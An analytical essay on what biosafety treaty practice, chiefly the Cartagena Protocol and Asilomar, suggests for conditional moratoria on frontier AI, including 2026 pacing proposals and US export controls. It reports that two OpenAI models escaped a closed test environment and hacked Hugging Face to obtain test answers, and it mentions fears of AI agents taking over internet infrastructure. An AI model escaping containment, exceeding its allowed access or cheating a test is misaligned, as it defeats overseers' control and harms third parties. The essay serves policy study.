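# What biosafety treaty practice teaches about conditional moratoria on frontier AI capabilities

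## Modified organisms, precaution and the proposals to pause frontier AI

A conditional moratorium is a ban on an activity that lasts until stated conditions hold. Since the 1990s governments have applied such pauses to genetically modified organisms (GMOs) through national laws and decisions of treaty conferences, and under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty with more than 170 member countries. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, began to ask for ways to slow down frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of their proposals have the same form as a biosafety pause.

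### What a modified organism is, and what people feared

The Protocol uses the term living modified organism (LMO), while everyday speech and EU law use "GMO". Article 3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines an LMO as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material that comes from modern biotechnology. A modified maize kernel that could sprout is therefore an LMO, but the Protocol doesn't cover oil from the same maize because the oil isn't living.

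Genetic modification techniques date from the early 1970s. Tsioumani's short history *Biosafety* (2021) lists the first products: human insulin from modified microbes in the 1980s, then in 1994 a slow-ripening tomato called Flavr Savr, which failed commercially. The global argument began with the two crops that followed, Bt cotton, which makes its own insecticide, and a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

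Sceptics worried that modified genes would pass to wild relatives of the crop, and that a plant with a built-in insecticide would kill useful insects along with the pest. In food, they feared unexpected toxins or allergens and a rise in antibiotic resistance. They also feared that a handful of seed companies would control the world's food production and that small farmers would depend on them. The biological worries were more acute because nobody can recall an organism that has started to breed in the wild. Supporters pointed to better yields, fewer pesticides and new medicines. Tsioumani, writing more than 25 years after the tomato, still found the debate polarised.

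### Precaution, weak and strong

Under the Protocol's precautionary approach, a government may act on fears like these before anyone has confirmed them. The approach comes from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

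This is a fairly modest rule. It removes one excuse for doing nothing but does not require a ban, and it has qualifiers: the damage must be serious or irreversible, the measures must be worth their cost, and states apply the rule "according to their capabilities". Lawyers and philosophers call this the weak form of precaution, in which uncertainty does not forbid action. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology, who may not proceed until they have proved it safe. The Protocol is closer to the weak form. A government may refuse an LMO when the evidence about its effects is insufficient, as Tsioumani explains, but it does not have to.

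How a pause ends depends largely on whether it rests on the weak or the strong form of the precautionary principle. A government that pauses on weak-form grounds has judged a risk and can revise that judgement as evidence comes in. A strong-form pause ends when the producer proves safety, but no number of field trials can prove that a crop will never harm anything. Unless someone sets the standard of proof in advance, a strong-form pause can become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

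### The parts of a pause, and the first example

A conditional moratorium has to specify five things: the trigger (the event or finding that starts it), the scope (the activities that must stop), who has the authority to decide, who verifies that the others have stopped, and the exit (the condition on which work resumes).

The earliest pause in genetic engineering had most of these. In 1973, scientists who were combining DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, an Academy committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly called in July 1974 for a halt to a large category of experiments until the field could plan a way forward. One worry was that somebody would accidentally create a cancer-causing agent. About 150 people then met at Asilomar, California, on 24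 February 1975. According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, which draws on Berg's recollections, they ended the pause by estimating the risk of each type of experiment, matching safety rules to the estimates and agreeing that research should continue under strict limits. Official US guidelines followed in July 1976.

A suspicion of harm, rather than an accident, prompted the pause. It covered a set of experiments and was due to end with a scheduled meeting. The researchers made the decisions themselves and were, as the biologist Roy Curtiss told Greenfieldboyce (2025), "essentially evaluating their own work". They had a motive to be strict because lawyers at the meeting warned them that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they were careless, according to Connecticut Public (2025). The pause lacked verification. Nobody inspected the laboratories,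 and compliance depended on the word of a fairly small group of colleagues.

That pause stopped research. A pause can instead stop release (for a crop, planting it in the open) or trade (bringing it into a country). Release and trade are easy to confuse, but a case from southern Africa shows the difference. In late 2002, when food shortages threatened up to 13 million people there, it emerged that three-quarters of the maize the United States had donated might be modified. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe said they would accept it if it was milled first. Milled maize can't be planted, so those governments could allow the import and still prevent a release. Zambia refused the grain altogether.

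After Asilomar, responsibility for regulating biosafety passed slowly from scientists to governments. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Protocol, contained the first international biosafety rules and required its members to consider a separate agreement. They set up a working group in November 1995. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, failed in February 1999, mainly because of disagreements over trade, but the members adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000. It entered into force on 11 September 2003, years after modified cotton and soybeans had gone on sale.

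### The AI proposals of 2026

In March 2023 more than 10,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the laboratories continued. Researchers soon developed more careful designs for a pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a conditional moratorium in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test would trigger a pause. For three years such proposals remained mostly a subject for academics and campaigners.

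AI now does much of the work of building AI. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. No model yet builds its own successor without people, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one may be able to soon.

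In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

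A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

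The request is narrower than the headlines about it. It doesn't specify what would start or end a pause, and it asks nobody to slow down today. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to have one later. They are going to a government because the companies are competing. All of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

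Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He now wanted to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build it. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of AI agents had pursued a goal with what he called fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

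Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research.

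Altman and Musk welcomed the essay. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should regulate itself at all, let alone on the advice of the man whose company was ahead of its competitors. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so it does little to address Karpf's objection to self-regulation.

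The closest thing so far to a real conditional moratorium is a delay Anthropic imposed on itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. The delay has a scope and an exit condition, but Anthropic itself decides whether the condition has been met. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. As The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), this is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everybody.

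These are small measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It estimates that the postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These figures are very uncertain, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. They want to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. This is the strong form of precaution. Amodei, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is much closer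 to the weak form.

### Why compare the two

People who look for a precedent in biology usually choose Asilomar. In October, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example, and called the difficulty a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Berg himself had noticed why the example transfers badly. His colleagues mostly worked in public institutions and could meet and speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies.

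The later fight over modified crops is a better match. Companies had products on the market, exporting countries had income at stake, and a few firms supplied most of the technology. Governments had to decide about harms that one side thought likely and the other thought imaginary, and there had been no disaster that both sides recognised. Frontier AI is in much the same position. Even Amodei grants that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Much of the biosafety record concerns what governments do while experts disagree about the harms. Nuclear arms control, which some experts prefer as a model, is less similar in this respect because nobody disputes what a nuclear weapon does.

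The comparison between LMOs and AI models is far from perfect. The Protocol's rules apply mainly to the movement of LMOs from one country to another, so they depend on customs officers being able to turn back physical goods such as seeds. Anyone who holds a trained model's file can copy it, whereas seeds need land and a growing season to reproduce. Customers abroad can also use a model without receiving the file, because it can run on servers in another country.

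An import rule would not have covered one of the two OpenAI models in the July attack, a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Refusing a model also would not protect the country that refuses it. A government that turns away modified maize keeps most of it out of its own fields, but the attack that Amodei fears would reach computers in countries that had never admitted the model. A pause on frontier AI would therefore have to bind the producer, whereas the Protocol gives its main powers to the importer. The producers' governments have a reason to resist, because American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

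Amodei's warning in September covered the next 6 to 12 months, but the Protocol took almost eight years to get from a working group to entry into force. If governments began work on an AI treaty this month and kept to that timetable, the treaty would take effect in the autumn of 2034.

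## How the Cartagena Protocol was negotiated, and who stayed out

Governments took just over four years to negotiate the Protocol. Six countries that exported genetically modified crops resisted it for most of that time and won much of what they wanted in the final text, but only one of them joined. An AI treaty would start from a similar position, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has already rejected the idea.

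### From the mandate to Cartagena

Developing countries demanded a treaty. Malaysia raised biosafety in 1990 or 1991, during the talks on the parent convention, according to Chee's *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*. That account comes from Third World Network, a campaign group on the developing countries' side. The United States resisted, and its negotiators insisted on the term "living modified organism", which they thought less alarming than the alternatives.

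The American case against a treaty was reasonable at the time. Pomerance (2000), who ran US policy on the talks until after Cartagena, sets it out in *The Biosafety Protocol*. Ten years of experience had produced no sign that modified organisms were a serious threat to the environment, and governments could do more to protect biodiversity by tackling invasive species, whose damage nobody questioned. Other governments were not persuaded, and in Jakarta in November 1995 they gave a working group a mandate to write a protocol "specifically focusing on transboundary movement", meaning movement from one country to another. That wording was a compromise over scope, and it is why the Protocol has detailed rules for shipments and very few for what a country grows at home.

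The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999, and for most of that time countries stated their positions without bargaining over them. Lim reports in *The core issues in the Biosafety Protocol* that by the last meeting the draft contained more than 670 square brackets, which negotiators put around words they have not agreed on. In the summer of 1998, the United States and five other exporters met in Miami and formed a bloc. Four more blocs had formed by the end of the Cartagena meeting. Cosbey and Burgiel (2000), in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety: An analysis of results*, describe them roughly as follows.

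| Bloc | Members | Interest | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | Exports of modified seed and grain | No consent procedure for bulk commodities; existing trade rules stay in force; import bans need scientific evidence |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including China | Much of the world's biodiversity, and often no regulator able to protect it | Consent for all LMOs; strong precaution; liability for damage; room to weigh social and economic effects |
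| European Union | Its member states | Voters angry about mad cow disease and dioxin in chicken | Precaution; identification of modified goods; no clause putting trade rules first |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, later New Zealand | Mixed: some had advanced biotechnology, some had rich biodiversity | Broad scope and precaution; wording that others could accept |
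| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region, several of them preparing to join the EU | Rules that their administrations could apply | Usually those of the EU or the Like-Minded Group |

The main dispute was over bulk commodities, the maize, soybeans and canola imported for food, animal feed or processing. The Miami Group argued that nobody intended to plant these, so they posed little threat to biodiversity, and that the volumes were too large for a consent procedure to work. (Monsanto estimated that farmers had planted over 32 million hectares of North America with its modified seed in 1999.) Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, who spoke for the Like-Minded Group, replied that "a seed is a seed". Farmers in poor countries might well plant grain sold as food. The same worry led Zambia's neighbours to ask for milled maize in 2002.

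The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it could do everything in the talks except vote, as Third World Network noted at the time, and Canada became the Miami Group's main spokesman. Lacking a vote did little to weaken the American position, because environmental treaties usually need consensus and the group's six countries could block an agreement that 130 others wanted.

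### The collapse

More than 600 people from 138 countries' delegations, companies and campaign groups came to Cartagena in February 1999 to finish the text. The fullest record is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety (BSWG-6)* (1999), from a reporting service that covers environmental talks. With a day to go before the official deadline, the chair, Veit Koester of Denmark, issued his own text to get past the disputed passages. More than 50 countries expressed reservations about it. Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then took over and convened ten negotiators to represent the various groups.

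On the last night, the EU offered a package that conceded a lot to the exporters. It would have postponed the decision on how to treat commodities to the first meeting of the treaty's members, and deleted the paragraph that allowed an importer to refuse an LMO without full scientific certainty. Every other bloc accepted, but the Miami Group refused and proposed suspending the meeting, which broke up at about 5:30 a.m. on 24 February. GRAIN's *Sprouting up trade rush supersedes biosafety* quotes Egziabher's closing remark: "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries."

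The refusal made sense for exporters. If the talks failed, the grain trade would continue under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which suited them because they require a scientific basis for import restrictions. If the exporters accepted the package, the treaty's members would settle the question exporters cared about most at a later meeting, where the United States, as a non-member, would have no vote. Pomerance sums up the official American view as "no agreement is preferable to a bad agreement". Being able to accept failure gave the exporters a great advantage over blocs that needed an agreement.

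### Why the exporters came back

Over the next eleven months, going without a treaty became harder for the exporters. European governments were blocking approvals of new modified crops, European shoppers were rejecting modified food, and GRAIN expected many more countries to pass laws against unwanted imports. Exporters therefore faced restrictions with or without a treaty, but without one, each importer would set its own procedure.

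They also tried to move the subject to a forum that suited them better. Before the WTO's ministerial meeting in Seattle in late 1999, Canada proposed a WTO working party on biotechnology, and the United States and Japan made similar proposals. Developing countries opposed the idea, and several European environment ministers flew to Seattle to disagree openly with the EU's trade commissioner, who had been ready to concede it. The Seattle meeting failed, for this and many other reasons, which left the biosafety talks as the only forum available.

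Mayr built on what had worked at Cartagena. Midway through that meeting, many delegates had complained that a few countries were settling things in closed rooms, but by the end they were praising the openness of his group of ten, and other delegations crowded in to watch its last hours. At informal talks in Vienna in September 1999, he sat two spokespeople from each bloc at a round table, an arrangement delegates named the "Vienna setting". He picked the speaking order by drawing coloured stuffed animals from a bag. BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999) reported no major breakthrough in Vienna, but the talks did isolate the core disputes: the scope of the treaty, the rules for commodities, and the relationship with other agreements. Negotiators from 133 governments met again in Montreal in January 2000 and adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on the 29th.

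### What each concession bought

The exporters' biggest gain was a lighter procedure for commodities. The Protocol's consent procedure, advance informed agreement, applies only to LMOs intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. For commodities, a country that approves a crop for its own market must announce the approval in a public database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, within 15 days. It is then up to importing countries to have rules in place. This exempted most of the trade from the consent procedure. In return, importers got commodities included in the treaty, which the Miami Group had resisted for a year and a half, and an explicit right to restrict them under national law.

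Importers also got precaution into the operative text. The Miami Group of exporters had argued that mentions in the preamble, the statement of objectives and the annex on risk assessment were enough. The other four blocs wanted it in the article on decisions, where it would have practical effect, and it now appears both there and in the article on commodities. The EU had offered to drop the precaution paragraph at Cartagena. By holding out, the exporters lost that concession but gained certainty about commodities.

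The Miami Group accepted precaution in exchange for a sentence about trade law. Negotiators settled the two together on the final day, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000). One recital in the preamble, included for the Miami Group, rules out any reading of the treaty that would mean "a change in the rights and obligations" that members have under existing agreements (Centre for International Law, *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000). The next, included for the EU, states that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". Both recitals are in the preamble rather than in an article, as the Like-Minded Group preferred.

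Together, the two sentences give a judge no rule for resolving a conflict between the Protocol and a trade agreement. Cosbey and Burgiel called the result "a conflict postponed, rather than a conflict avoided". At home, each side quoted the sentence that supported its position. The U.S. State Department told Americans that the Protocol "in no way changes" WTO rights and obligations. When a WTO panel later had to consider the Protocol, it set the treaty aside because the complaining countries had not joined.

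The last issue settled was the EU's demand that shipping documents identify modified grain. Exporters feared that this would force them to keep modified and ordinary crops apart from farm to port. After midnight, the negotiators agreed that documents would state that a cargo "may contain" LMOs, with the details to follow within two years of the treaty's entry into force. Some delegates were surprised that the talks nearly failed over labels rather than precaution. Both sides could later interpret the wording on precaution as they liked, but the cost of separating grain was immediate and easy to calculate.

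Negotiators postponed all rules on liability for damage, a priority for the Like-Minded Group. The Protocol instead called for a later process to address liability, with a target of four years. Governments adopted a supplementary liability treaty in October 2010, and it entered into force in March 2018. It has 55 members, not including China or Brazil.

Both sides had reason to welcome the delay, since each had kept what it valued most. Pomerance thought the Montreal text "far superior" to anything on offer in Cartagena, and Chee, on the opposite side, called the collapse of the Cartagena talks "a blessing in disguise". Frank Loy, who led the American delegation, said in his *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol* (2000) that exporters would benefit from "more predictable access to foreign markets". Without a treaty, they could no longer count on such access.

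### Who joined

The Protocol has 173 parties, counting the EU as one, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). It needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, and none of the first 50 came from a member of the Miami Group.

Five of those six countries are still not parties to the protocol. The sixth, Uruguay, became one in 2012. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* shows that Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, and that Australia and the United States never signed. Only members of the parent convention may join the protocol, so the United States is not eligible. Russia, which was not in the Miami Group, also never signed.

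The Protocol's parties include countries that grow and export modified crops as well as importers. Brazil, now the world's largest soybean exporter, has been a party since 2004, and India, Paraguay and South Africa, which also grow modified crops, are parties too. During the talks, the Miami Group correctly predicted that developing countries would adopt the technology and that their interests would shift, but those countries stayed in the treaty.

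Article 24 sets a loose standard for trade between members and non-members. Such trade must be "consistent with the objective" of the Protocol, and members may make separate agreements with non-members to govern it. The Protocol defines export and import as movement from one member to another, so the United States, as a non-member, has no treaty duty to notify anybody when an American company exports seed. A grain-exporting country therefore gives up very little by staying outside the Cartagena Protocol. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was much tougher on non-members, because it barred its members from trading the chemicals it controlled with them.

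### How far an importers' treaty can bind producers

American exporters still have to follow the rules of the countries they sell to. Pomerance notes this in explaining why Washington cared about a treaty it could not join. A member applies its national law to every cargo that reaches its ports, wherever the exporter is based, so importing countries can in effect bind producers in countries outside the treaty.

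This claim needs some caution, partly because much of the pressure did not come from the treaty. European law on releasing modified organisms predates it, and Pomerance wrote in 2000 that the market was "speaking louder than any rules-based approach". The power to refuse a cargo is also much more useful to a rich market with other suppliers than to a country short of food.

The more important limit is that an import rule governs only what crosses the border. It can affect production indirectly if exporters must keep crops separate, starting in the field, to satisfy a customer, but the "may contain" compromise spared them most of that work. An American farmer who sells to an American mill has no reason to think about the Protocol. This matters less for biosafety than it might seem, because an importer mainly wants to protect its own fields.

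### The exporters' bloc in AI

In AI, the United States is the obvious candidate for the Miami Group's role. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and a UN-backed scientific panel had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address.

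In the Cartagena talks of the 1990s, American negotiators were defending their industry from a treaty. Now some AI industry leaders want more international coordination than their government does. The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, though these requests fall well short of a pause.

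China is harder to place because it sat in the Like-Minded Group in the 1990s and joined the Protocol in 2005, but is the second-largest producer of AI. The six members of the Miami Group could act together because they all sold grain and wanted open markets. The United States and China each want to avoid limits themselves but would like the other to be limited. They are therefore more likely to hold separate vetoes than to form a bloc, and a deal would have to satisfy both.

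Britain is trying something closer to the Compromise Group's role. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but nothing in the outline amounts to a pause. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement, as the Miami Group did at Cartagena.

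In the meantime, countries without frontier developers can use access to their markets as leverage. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. This is the importers' strategy from the Protocol, and it could work for products on sale, because AI companies need customers to pay for their computing and a market the size of the EU is expensive to lose. Some countries also have leverage that grain importers never had, because they supply the producers. The most advanced AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands. But both countries rely on the United States for their security, and it is very doubtful that either would use this leverage against its wishes.

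Controls on market access do not affect a model that a company keeps for itself, and the company can use that model to speed up its own research for months without selling it. The nearest equivalent in the Protocol is "contained use", meaning work with an LMO inside a facility whose safeguards effectively limit its contact with the outside world. The Protocol exempts LMOs shipped for contained use from the consent procedure. This exemption is sensible if the containment holds, but the containment around OpenAI's models failed in July.

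An importing country could try to get around this by attaching conditions to the company instead of the product, barring sales unless inspectors can see what the company runs internally. Aguirre's proposal for licences "both pre-development and pre-release" goes in this direction. This is probably the strongest leverage that countries without developers have, but it has two weaknesses. The inspectors would need access in another country, whose government might forbid it. And the threat of losing sales would be least effective when it matters most, since a company that thinks it is close to automating its own research may decide that a foreign market is worth giving up.

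### Is a treaty without the leading producers worth having?

There is a decent case that a treaty is worth having even if leading countries stay out. The Protocol gave countries with no biosafety law a procedure they could adopt and a legal basis for refusing imports, so a small importer did not have to face a large exporter alone. It entered into force without the Miami Group, Uruguay joined later, and Brazil became a major exporter while a member. The Protocol is still active. Its members met in Yerevan in October 2026, and the conference adopted a decision on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). An AI treaty among willing countries could likewise settle definitions, train evaluators and set up a channel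 for reporting incidents. If a serious accident then changed opinion in the United States, it could join the existing system, which would be much faster than creating one.

Cosbey and Burgiel wrote in 2000 that the Protocol's entry into force would be "less significant" without the major exporters. The absence of the leading countries would matter even more for an AI pause, because a country cannot protect itself by refusing a model. If the United States and China stay out, a country that signs commits only to stop work it was not doing. Such a treaty could be useful preparation for a pause, but the pause itself would need at least those two governments.

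One provision of the Protocol would help if they joined. Article 2 requires each member to ensure that the "development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of LMOs prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity, at home as well as at the border. Of the treaty's provisions, it comes closest to placing a duty on producers. One bloc objected to it in Montreal, but it survived unchanged.

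## Prior consent: defaults, deadlines and decisions under uncertainty

Under the Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure, an exporter must ask permission before the first shipment of modified seed and normally wait for an answer. In June 2026 the US government began holding back AI models in a similar way, but with far fewer written rules. In both cases, much depends on what happens if the government never answers.

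### From notification to decision

Articles 7 to 10 of the treaty (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) set out the procedure. It starts with a written notification to the importing country's competent authority, the office that the country has chosen to handle such requests. The exporting country must either send the notification or require the exporter to send it, and must have a law requiring the information to be accurate. Annex I lists what the notification must contain, including the identity of the organism, the modification, the intended use and any existing risk assessment.

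The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notification in writing. It must confirm the date of receipt, say whether the file looks complete, and choose between its own law (which must be consistent with the Protocol) and the procedure in Article 10. If it chooses Article 10, it must tell the exporter within the same 90 days which of two defaults applies. Either the exporter must wait for written consent, or it can ship after at least 90 more days without that consent. Silence therefore counts as consent only if the government has said so in writing beforehand.

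A government that requires written consent has 270 days from receiving the notification to approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline by a defined period. It sends its answer to the exporter and the Biosafety Clearing-House, and must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. Missing either deadline does not count as consent.

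If a company in one member country wants to sell drought-tolerant maize seed in another, the importing country's government has 270 days to decide. The decision can take much longer, because time spent waiting for information doesn't count toward the 270 days.

| Date | Days on the clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 0 | The authority receives the notification |
| 30 May 2027 | 90 | On the last permitted day, it acknowledges receipt and tells the company to wait for written consent |
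| 29 July 2027 | 150 | It asks for another season of data on how far the pollen travels, and the clock stops |
| 14 February 2028 | 150 | The company delivers the data, and the clock restarts |
| 13 June 2028 | 270 | The authority extends the deadline by 90 days |
| 11 September 2028 | 360 | The new deadline passes without a word |

If the clock had never stopped, the deadline would have been 26 November 2027. More than 18 months after applying, the company still can't ship, and Article 10 sets no maximum length for an extension. A refusal might even have been better for the company, because an exporter can ask the importer to review a decision in light of new evidence.

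### Deciding without enough evidence

Article 10(6) is the precaution paragraph that the exporters tried to keep out of the treaty. It is one long sentence, and each part has a function.

The sentence begins with "lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge". The uncertainty has to come from missing evidence, so a government that has plenty of evidence and simply dislikes the crop can't rely on this paragraph. The evidence must concern "the extent of the potential adverse effects" on biodiversity in the importing country, taking human health into account. Damage in a third country doesn't count. Nor does the paragraph repeat Principle 15's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. (An exporter could argue that the threshold applies anyway, because Article 1 of the Protocol refers to Principle 15.)

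Such uncertainty "shall not prevent" the importer from "taking a decision, as appropriate". This permits but does not require a refusal, and equally permits approval with strict conditions. The decision must aim to "avoid or minimize" the potential harm, so the importer cannot use the paragraph to protect local seed companies from competition.

Under the rest of Article 10, an importer that refuses because it doesn't know enough must still have carried out or obtained a risk assessment, and must explain the refusal.

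World trade law requires governments that impose provisional bans to look for the missing evidence, but Article 10(6) does not. A refusal can therefore last as long as the evidence is missing, and the government that refused may be content with that. In practice, the exporter has to pay for more research and ask again. This seems fair, since the exporter will profit from the sale, but it doesn't work when the missing evidence is about how the crop behaves in the importer's own fields, next to its own wild plants, and the importer allows no field trials. The exporter then has no way to get that evidence.

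### Grain works the other way round

The treaty has no procedure for holding back shipments of grain and other commodities, so the importer has to act under its own law. A developing country that has no such law can declare that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment and within 270 days. Failure to decide by then implies neither consent nor refusal, unless the country has specified otherwise.

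Article 11 has the same precaution paragraph but a different default. If a ministry does nothing, seed awaiting approval stays out, but grain will probably come in because customs officers have no rule to enforce.

### How often governments use the procedure

The official record suggests that governments don't use advance informed agreement much. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Notification Requirements (Article 8)* (2012), only 76 of the 143 members that reported on their laws required their exporters to notify the importing country, and none described any experience of applying the requirement.

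The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020), which compared members' reports with those from the earlier round, has the most recent figures on the procedure itself. Only 19 members, about a fifth of those that answered, had received a notification for a release into the environment. Of the 15 that had made a decision, seven reported approvals with conditions, two approvals without conditions and two prohibitions. Some of the others may have asked for information or more time.

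These numbers count countries rather than applications, so a country that decided fifty cases counts once. They give little support to the fear that importers would use the procedure to refuse everything. But exporters may not bother to apply to a country they expect to refuse them, and the data would not show those cases.

The number of decisions in the Clearing-House doesn't measure how often countries used advance informed agreement, because it combines decisions on seed with decisions on grain, including approvals for a country's own market. The Clearing-House held 2,428 decisions in January 2020, up from 876 eight years earlier, and members had made 2,134 of them.

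Much of the trade in LMOs falls outside the consent procedure. It excludes grain, LMOs for contained use, LMOs in transit, most medicines for people, and seed from non-members such as the United States. Only the first shipment of a particular LMO needs consent, and a member can exempt whole categories in advance.

Many governments also lack the means to run the procedure. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), members noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the laws they needed. The Convention's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) found only limited progress since. The next official review won't show how much members use the procedure, because the indicators listed in the Convention's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* include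 no count of notifications or of decisions under Article 10.

### The American controls of June 2026

President Trump's executive order on frontier AI, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. As Just Security pointed out, it also cites no statute that would authorize one, and courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without that authority.

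Ten days later the Commerce Department took another route and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular item now needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company disabled access to both models that day.

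The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies on Anthropic's account of its contents. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. The legal basis was also new. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

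Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. He publicly explained that the department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

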